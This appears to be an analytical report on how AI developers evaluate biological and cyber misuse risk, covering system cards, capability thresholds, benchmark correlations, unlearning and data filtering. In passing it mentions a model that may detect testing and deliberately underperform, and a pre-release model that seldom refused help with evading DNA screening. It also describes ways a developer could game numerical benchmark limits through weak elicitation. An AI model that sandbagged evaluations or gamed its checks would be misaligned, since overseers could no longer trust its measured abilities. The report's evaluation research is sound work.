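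The conclusion is much weaker for Kimi K3. Reflection AI treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the average unreliable, which is reasonable if the average is what matters. But most people who try to build a weapon will fail, and the danger comes from the few who succeed. One success in ten attempts isn't evidence that the model is harmless, though it could be a fluke or reflect that person's own talent. A third group without any model would have helped show whether the model contributed.

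Refusals may also explain part of the difference between the groups. In a separate test of 398 high-risk biology requests, Reflection AI found that Beam refused 64.6%, while ten of the other twelve models refused 35.9% or fewer. If refusals held back the participants in the trial, they would not hold back someone who had downloaded the model and trained it not to refuse.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2

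OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has separate biology tests for two levels of danger, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the definitions from OpenAI's safety framework. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

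*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's decision to place both GPT-6.2 models at High for biology and chemistry and at Critical for cybersecurity. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Reflection AI had equally inconclusive evidence from its trial but concluded that there was no material uplift.

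Several of the tests for GPT-6.2 are a long way from multiple-choice questions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes four that were new to readers of these reports:

- Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. Since the results are private, the model cannot have memorised them.
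- EUREKA-Bench requires the model to develop new computational methods for biology. OpenAI grades the accuracy of a method and its novelty separately.
- Sequitur Research, an outside group, simulated several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance.
- Two experts in pandemic science worked with a version without safeguards and tried to draw out ideas for new threats with short, open-ended prompts. They found it weak at combining known biology into anything new.

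OpenAI calls the first two tests exploratory and has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result in the laboratory simulation. These tests probably resemble real misuse more closely than a quiz does, but nobody yet knows how to interpret their scores. The experts' verdict is easier to interpret, but it covers only the early search for ideas. The short prompts also imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, while the Critical level is largely about what experts could do.

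On the established tests, OpenAI mainly compares GPT-6.2 Astra with its own previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that the newer model did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests and made a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz is wary of these results because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested, and a model that can do this could deliberately underperform.

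SecureBio, an outside assessor, likewise saw no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability. It had access to the model from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and modestly higher on the pathogen test, but lower on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

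SecureBio's most consequential finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test on evading DNA screening, with OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. Comparing ability scores would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task, slightly less than its predecessor's 72.8%.

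Refusals also make it harder to compare scores between reports. Reflection AI counted a refusal on the Virology Capabilities Test as a wrong answer, but SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the nine-point gap between Beam and GPT-6.2 Astra is only approximate. The effect can be large. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that two comparison models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests, yet scored higher than the new model on the questions they answered.

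Developers present some misuse-relevant scores as achievements in their reports and announcements. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, alongside 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section on beneficial abilities, such as medicinal chemistry and genomics, followed by tests of biological risk. Some of these tests, such as repairing faulty laboratory procedures, measure skills that ordinary research also needs.

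### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of these policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the nine define their thresholds in words. The table gives four of these thresholds as they stood in December 2025, with Reflection AI's later rating for comparison.

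| Developer and level | Who receives the help | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | None stated |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts for new threats, people with medium skill for known ones | None stated |
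| Reflection AI, Limited | Anyone | Comparable open-weight models |

When a company defines a threshold in words, it has to judge whether its test results meet it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran private uplift trials with novices, tested how well the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used the public benchmark LAB-Bench. It then had to judge whether the results showed that the model could "significantly help" people with basic training. OpenAI also defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do. It assessed GPT-6 Astra against that level using public and private benchmarks, expert judgement and a comparison with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

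*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes xAI and the coding company Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies it covers. Even these two leave considerable room for judgement. xAI's policy outlines quantitative thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", without committing it to act on them. Magic describes its danger levels as illustrative, words its biological threshold much as other companies do, and commits to developing detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

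A numerical limit has advantages over a phrase like "meaningful uplift". If the benchmark is public, outsiders can run it and check whether the model exceeds the limit. A company under pressure to release a model will find it harder to explain away a score of 62% against a limit of 60% than to decide that some uplift fell short of meaningful. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a regulator might find it much easier to establish a breach of a numerical limit than of a vague one.

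Limits on misuse-relevant benchmarks also have serious disadvantages. A company normally wants its model to do well on a benchmark, but a limit rewards a low score. The simplest way to get one is to test the model without bringing out its full ability. This can happen without cheating, since a team can leave its software untuned, as Reflection AI did for the hacking challenges. With a limit of 30 solved challenges out of 50, that choice could decide the rating. A company could also train its model to fail the particular questions in the test without making it less useful to an attacker.

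Numerical limits also go out of date quickly. A limit set at the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would now apply to all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison. A limit on ExploitBench could no longer register any improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Companies will then want to raise the limit or change the test, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether the revision is sensible or just convenient. Microsoft says it prefers thresholds described in words because flexibility is needed while understanding of these risks is still developing.

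The most serious problem with a limit on benchmark scores is that it needs an argument connecting it to harm. Choosing 60% over 50% or 70% requires a reason, and for most benchmarks nobody has shown that misuse becomes more likely or more damaging at any particular score. An expert's score is a natural limit, but exceeding it shows only that a model answers more questions correctly than experts do.

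Benchmark limits are much easier to defend when crossing one triggers further testing, because if the limit is too low, the company pays for an unnecessary study. A limit that directly permits or forbids a release has to be approximately correct, and the evidence needed to set one does not exist yet.

### How each release raises the baseline

The argument for Reflection AI's standard is strong. Kimi K3 can already be downloaded, whether or not Reflection AI releases Beam. If a malicious person can get the same help from Kimi K3, releasing Beam adds little harm. But every other developer can make the same argument, and they can now cite Beam too.

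The open-weight baseline also cannot fall, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If a developer finds out two years later that an open-weight model was dangerous, people can still use it, so it stays in the baseline.

Comparing a new model with many rivals at once makes the standard even looser. Suppose model A leads the field in virology, model B in chemistry and model C in hacking. If a new model matches each of them in its best subject, every score has a precedent, even though no existing model combines all three abilities. An attacker who needs several of those abilities would be better off with the new model. This is a fairly minor concern for Beam, because a single rival, GLM-5.2, beats it on virology, chemistry and one of the DNA tasks and is only 0.3 points behind on the pathogen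 test. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing every result with a single named model.

A new model can also add to the risk by being cheaper to run, regardless of its benchmark scores. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models in its class use.

Comparisons with a company's own earlier models have a similar weakness, because small changes from one model to the next are reassuring only if the safeguards already match the danger of the earlier model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a model, first released in June, that set records on three of SecureBio's measures. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was being compared with GPT-6 Astra, and a gain of another few points in virology counted as a mixed result.

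Fixed baselines such as OpenAI's "tools available in 2021" and Google DeepMind's "without generative AI" prevent this drift because new releases cannot change them. But as models improve, nearly all the leading ones will exceed the same baseline, and it will no longer help a company decide which of them needs the most care. A fixed baseline can also require a company to maintain expensive safeguards on abilities that a rival gives away for free. Those safeguards hurt the company commercially and, while the rival's model remains available, reduce total risk by less than they appear to.

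## Do misuse-relevant scores rise with general scores?

Across models of very different strength, misuse-relevant scores rise quite closely with general scores. The link is much weaker among the leading models, which are the ones developers most need to compare, and developers can break it by changing what a model learns. They therefore can't safely assume that a new model is about as good at virology and hacking as a deployed model with the same GPQA score, and skip most of their misuse-relevant tests on that basis.

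### Evidence from the open models of 2023 and 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the link while investigating a different problem. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, which would let a company present a stronger model as a safer one. To check this, they needed a single number for each model's general ability, which they worked out and used as follows:

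1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. A model's value on this sum is its capabilities score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.
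3. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by their results on it and by their capabilities scores, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

They repeated the exercise with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to hold a conversation. The table shows how scores on three general benchmarks and the three parts of WMDP correlate with general ability.

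| Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| GPQA | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Models with more general ability knew more about the hazardous subjects WMDP covers. Ren and colleagues print the WMDP figures with a minus sign, which is easy to misread. They reversed scores where necessary so that a higher number always means a safer model, and a model counts as safer on WMDP if it gets more questions wrong. The table undoes the reversal.

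The correlations for WMDP are very high. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. Among chat models, the biosecurity part of WMDP correlated more strongly with the general capabilities score than GPQA did, and slightly more strongly than MMLU did, even though MMLU is one of the 12 benchmarks in that score. For the models of that time, WMDP was close to being another test of general knowledge.

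Ren and colleagues conclude that the potential for weaponisation increases significantly as models become more capable, but their data support only the narrower claim that knowledge increases. WMDP and MMLU also have the same four-option format, so a model that is good at eliminating wrong answers would do well on both. The models also differed enormously in strength. The weakest chat model, with half a billion parameters, had a capabilities score of −7.56 and the strongest had 4.85, so nearly any two tests of knowledge would rank the first below the second.

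### General ability and safe behaviour

General ability predicts how a model behaves much less well. Ren and colleagues measured how often chat models resisted direct requests for help with biological or chemical harm, and found that this rate had a correlation of only −0.09 with general ability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four safety benchmarks for AI agents. These benchmarks measure safe behaviour, not dangerous skill, so a weak correlation on them is not evidence that hacking or virology scores are independent of general ability. The audit does show how much a correlation can depend on the choice of metric and models.

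The clearest example is R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of what an AI agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Slightly more than half the records, 52.7%, are unsafe. Evaluators can score the labels in several ways:

- Recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.
- Specificity is the share of the harmless records that it labels safe.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.
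- F1, the benchmark's headline metric, combines recall with precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct.

A model that labelled every record unsafe would have a recall of 100%, a specificity of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. But its F1 would be 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models with usable results. Llama-3.1-8B came close to doing this, labelling only 4% of the harmless records safe.

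Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. Specificity had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. So someone could use the same answers to report either that R-Judge performance follows general ability or that it hardly does, depending on which metric they chose. The stronger models were probably better at recognising danger but not reliably better at identifying harmless records as safe.

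The choice of models mattered just as much. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but fell to 0.16 when they had tested 20. Specificity also appeared to trade off against safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Developers' reports often compare about seven models.

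A model's skill can still affect its score on a behaviour test. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA, had the best safety score. It may have refused more often or been too weak to finish the tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose unsafe actions and likewise finds this tendency largely unrelated to general ability, measured by users' votes on the LMArena website.

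### General capability indices

Since 2024, researchers have built better measures of general ability, which cover more benchmarks and much stronger models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of general benchmarks. Epoch built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score, because benchmarks agree in this way.

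*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed the approach behind the index. It adapts a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

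The formula helps in interpreting misuse-relevant scores because a steady rise in ability can look like a sudden jump on a particular test. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 145 should score 48% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. If the slope were 0.08 instead, the same gain in ability should raise the score by only ten points. A developer who sees a hacking score rise by 24 points should therefore check whether general benchmarks with a similar slope also jumped before concluding that the model has a new talent for hacking.

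Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of Epoch's own data, in which the main component, general capability, accounts for only about half the variation in scores. Of the benchmarks developers usually quote, GPQA Diamond is a reasonable stand-in for general capability because it has the largest weight in this component. A second, much weaker component distinguishes models that are good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models have the highest values on it.

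This weaker component is relevant to why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have a single underlying ability that affects every score, in which case virology scores will keep following general scores whatever developers do. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The link would then depend on what developers choose to train, and a company that started collecting training data for laboratory work could break it unintentionally. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, because it matches what Anthropic is known to have concentrated on.

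The uneven profile has persisted in later models, though less strongly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general index would suggest, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of that index in mathematics. Specialised models are a more extreme case, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that they may have a low ECI and still be very capable in their own field. A biology model trained almost entirely on genetic sequences could look harmless on any general index.

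### What happened to biology and hacking scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, has tracked several dangerous abilities since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models had begun to outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. In cybersecurity, they had progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some tasks that typically require ten years of experience. Over the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%.

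General ability was rising too. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI has increased by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate three months earlier was eight months.

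These trends are consistent with general ability driving dangerous ability, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Any two things that increase every year will correlate, and almost everything about AI has increased every year. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides slightly better evidence by following 12 commercial models from four families over 41 months of releases. Hazardous chemical and biological knowledge rose within every family, so the overall rise did not come from one company's training choices. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides general ability.

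Hacking ability is hard to compare directly with general ability. The general ECI includes almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every specialist index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A graph of the two rising together is therefore not evidence that hacking ability keeps pace with general ability. The Cyber ECI can still show a sudden jump, or a model that is much better at hacking than at other things.

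Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks for such a jump in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations. On the hacking index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many of the tests first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, which had hidden the gap.

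But the trend in that analysis is hacking ability over time, so a model can be ahead of it by being exceptionally good at hacking in particular or at everything. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance* quotes AISI's view that Mythos Preview's gains were probably a byproduct of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer could have predicted much of the jump from general tests, provided they included long coding tasks as well as exam questions.

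Different hacking tests can also rank models differently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on simulated networks where they must carry out a long attack alone. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack on a company network, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the leading models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from few exercises, and it cannot tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or persistence. Still, if one hacking test can be a poor guide to results on another, a science exam is unlikely to predict those results any better.

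### Why a strong trend can rank leading models poorly

All these correlations depend heavily on how different the compared models are, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball well in the whole population but poorly among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall.

Suppose the correlation between general scores and scores on a virology test is 0.9 across all models. General ability then accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variation in virology scores, and the other 0.19 comes from everything else, such as the training data, the developer's priorities and luck with the questions. Now suppose the standard deviation of general scores among the leading models is only 30% of that among all models. The part due to general ability shrinks to 0.81 × 0.3² ≈ 0.073, while the rest stays at 0.19. General ability now accounts for 0.073 out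 of 0.263, or about 28% of the variation, and the correlation falls to √0.28 ≈ 0.53.

The general formula, where *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the share of the full spread that remains, is

correlation in the narrower group = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

The table applies it to a full correlation of 0.9. Assuming both kinds of score follow a normal distribution, the last column gives the probability that, of two models picked at random from the group, the one with the higher general score also has the higher virology score. With no correlation, it would be 50%.

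| Share of the full spread | Correlation | Probability that general scores give the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

The 30% figure is realistic. In Ren and colleagues' published data, the spread in capabilities scores among the seven strongest chat models was about 31% of the spread among all 26. The calculation assumes that the relationship is linear and that the scatter around the line is equally large for weak and strong models. If leading developers all trained on similar material, their models might scatter less and the correlation would weaken less.

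Epoch AI describes the same effect in its own data. One benchmark in its collection covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and their rankings might well differ from one test to another.

Measurement error also matters more as the real differences between models shrink, because the error stays the same size. On the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a score near 55% has a standard error of about five points, and the gap between the best and worst of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested is only about two and a half times that. Luck may therefore partly explain why Kimi K3 scored just below Beam on this test despite its clear lead on general science.

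The correlation among leading models is hard to measure because there are so few of them. With eight models and an observed correlation of 0.53, the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.90. The true correlation could be nearly as strong as in the full population, or there could be none.

This is a problem for comparisons with a reference model, because developers choose a reference that is similar to the new model, and general scores are least informative when models are similar. A GPQA score could show that a model belongs with this year's models rather than those of two years ago, which helps a developer decide how much testing to do. But it could not reliably show which of two similar models knows more virology.

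### Breaking the link on purpose

Correlations cannot show whether dangerous ability comes with general ability or merely tends to appear at the same time. Removing the dangerous material from a model's training and checking which scores fall can provide better evidence.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

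The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. The removal took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points that Moonshot would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. Because points near the top of a scale are harder to gain, the loss comes to about a quarter of the improvement on the kind of curve that the ECI uses. Most of the gain in hacking evidently did not depend on the deleted material. It probably came from better programming and better work as an agent, which the company had strong commercial reasons to keep.

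Biological knowledge has proved easier to separate. In the paper that introduced WMDP, Li and colleagues also tested a form of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Their method disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text while keeping its processing of ordinary text steady. They applied it to three open models, and the table gives the results for two of them.

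| Model | WMDP biosecurity, before | WMDP biosecurity, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either test. Both models lost most of their measurable knowledge of hazardous biology and almost none of their general knowledge. Estimates of their biosecurity scores based on MMLU would then have been wrong by 30 points or more.

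Unlearning may hide knowledge instead of removing it, and further training can often bring it back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore kept the material out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered documents about biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, holding out through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

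The contrast with Moonshot's result may reflect a real difference between the fields. Much of the knowledge WMDP tests is in identifiable documents, whereas hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. But the tests also differ. Multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology largely test recall, which suffers when the source documents are missing, while a hacking exercise lets a model work things out. Filtering might look less effective if the biology tests also included long practical problems. The biology experiments also used models that are very small by today's standards, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology.

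Misuse-relevant scores can also rise when general scores do not. Someone who trained an open-weight model on a narrow collection of virology papers could raise its virology score a great deal without changing its MMLU score. A developer that relies on general scores would miss this increase in a rival's model, and would also miss the effect of filtering its own model's training data.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A low score on a closed-book test is therefore weak evidence that a model with internet access is safe. Developers who filter their training data should also test the model with the documents and tools that a user could give it.

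## What the tests leave out or get wrong

Comparisons between models usually take benchmark scores at face value. A score can mislead because the questions have little to do with the harm a developer is worried about, or because it poorly measures what the model can do. Researchers have audited benchmarks for both problems, and several of the errors they found make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

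### How little public benchmarks ask about misuse

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the 194,955 questions in six well-known public benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, relate to the risks in the European code of practice. The code lists abilities and tendencies that can make a model dangerous, such as skill at cyberattacks or a habit of making things up. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies from this list that the question tested. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions as a check. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

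Prandi and colleagues then grouped the abilities and tendencies under the Code's four main risks. The last column of the table shows the ability most directly involved in each risk.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (persuading or deceiving people) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such threats) |
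| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

The totals make coverage look better than it is. Most questions under manipulation are ordinary factual ones, which count because a wrong answer could be a hallucination. The 1,353 questions about lawlessness count towards both cyberattack and weapons.

The percentages are also uncertain for other reasons. The study has 115,700 questions from MMLU, more than seven times as many as the test contains, so it probably includes the practice material distributed with the test. The experts could also learn almost nothing about the rare categories from their check. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 most likely contains none, and the experts could not have found out whether the model overlooks them. But even if the model overlooked nine out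 of ten weapons questions, they would make up less than 0.1% of the total.

Prandi and colleagues left out WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and hacking exercises, so their result applies to common public benchmarks and not to every test developers run. Scores on a test can predict dangerous knowledge that its questions don't cover. But a developer who cites MMLU as evidence about weapons is relying entirely on that correlation, which is weakest among the leading models.

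### Fifty-seven ways to fail

A benchmark that covers the right subject can still lead people to a wrong decision. For *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways this could happen, along with 196 precautions. Their rating system, BenchRisk, scores each benchmark from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, where 100 means its makers have dealt with all the known risk. The table gives an example failure for each dimension and the scores of three tests that developers often quote.

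| Dimension | Example of a failure | GPQA | MMLU | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity: does the test stay informative? | Developers can run it as often as they like | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Correctness: is the score free of bias? | Language models wrote some of the questions, which may favour certain models | 70 | 36 | 41 |
| Comprehensiveness: do the questions cover the subject? | The subject is too broad for any set of questions to cover | 42 | 50 | 52 |
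| Consistency: is the score steady? | The grader performs poorly on every model | 36 | 62 | 37 |
| Intelligibility: do readers understand the result? | The score comes without a measure of uncertainty | 60 | 39 | 61 |

Each benchmark failure has a severity between 0 and 1, and McGregor and colleagues assume that the failure will happen unless the benchmark's makers take precautions. Letting developers run a benchmark without limit has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts how often developers can run it, which cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate gets the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public reasoning test, has no such restriction and gets no points.

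Most benchmarks do badly on longevity. AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52, but none of the others scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to the aims of benchmark writers. Most are academics, and their conferences encourage them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the severities are expert guesses. When five of the researchers rated one benchmark separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. At least one of them also helped to create AILuminate, which scored highest. The finding about longevity hardly depends on these numbers, however. Anyone can download GPQA and run it every day, so it would score poorly for longevity under almost any scheme.

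### What a correct answer is evidence for

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading evaluations as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognize the right answer, but a malicious user would usually need the model to produce it. Recognizing an answer is often easier. For example, many people who cannot name the capital of Laos could pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. The drop in accuracy on LABBench2 suggests that the difference can be large, although that benchmark changed more than the answer format.

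Batalis's other example is a test in which the model looks for an error planted in a laboratory protocol. A model that finds the error may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the practice of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. They add that invented errors may not resemble real ones. A malicious person could also look up the correct protocol, since the test-writers planted the errors in published ones.

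In Batalis's view, none of this makes the tests bad. A good test supports a narrow claim, and getting from there to the broad claim takes further argument. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) organises a review of the biosecurity literature around the step from what evaluations measure to an estimate of real-world risk.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of mid-2025 gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they largely supported Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. These positions are consistent because evidence too weak to establish a danger can also be too weak to rule it out. How a developer should act then depends on the consequences of being wrong, which the tests don't measure.

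### Errors that make a model look weaker

Refusals are a common cause of misleading scores, which can undermine even a narrow claim about a model. SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. The version meant for launch refused the task, while a version without refusal training got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. An evaluator who had only the launch version and marked each refusal as a wrong answer would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the task.

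Some refusals are hard to spot, and others are only partial. Jin and colleagues found that filters on the companies' servers silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests, depending on the model. SecureBio reported that on one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 declared a refusal in every run but often went on to give part of the answer.

Leaving refused questions out of the score only partly solves the problem, because the model may have answered the easier ones. Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right. It scores 45.5% if refusals are marked wrong and 70% if they are left out, but if it had answered every question it could have scored anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%. If it refuses 90%, as Claude Opus 4 did on SecureBio's pathogen test, the range is 7% to 97%. Adjusting for refusals can therefore create jumps in scores as well as remove them. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment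 and what comes next*, a commentary on an OpenAI model, attributes the few large rises in its biology scores to the way OpenAI adjusts for refusals. Testing a version without refusal training avoids the guesswork, but only the developer of a closed model can supply one.

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score, as refusals do, but is harder to detect. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 make simple mistakes that a user could correct in a minute, such as bad indentation in a script, on tasks where its biological reasoning was strong.

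Running each task once is another form of weak elicitation. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. The same agent, given the same task twice, often succeeded once and failed once, and harmless rewording of the instructions could make it fail. This inconsistency gives a business reason to distrust the agent, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one success, so the average success rate badly understates what a patient user could get. Attackers can usually recognise a successful attempt more easily in hacking than in biology.

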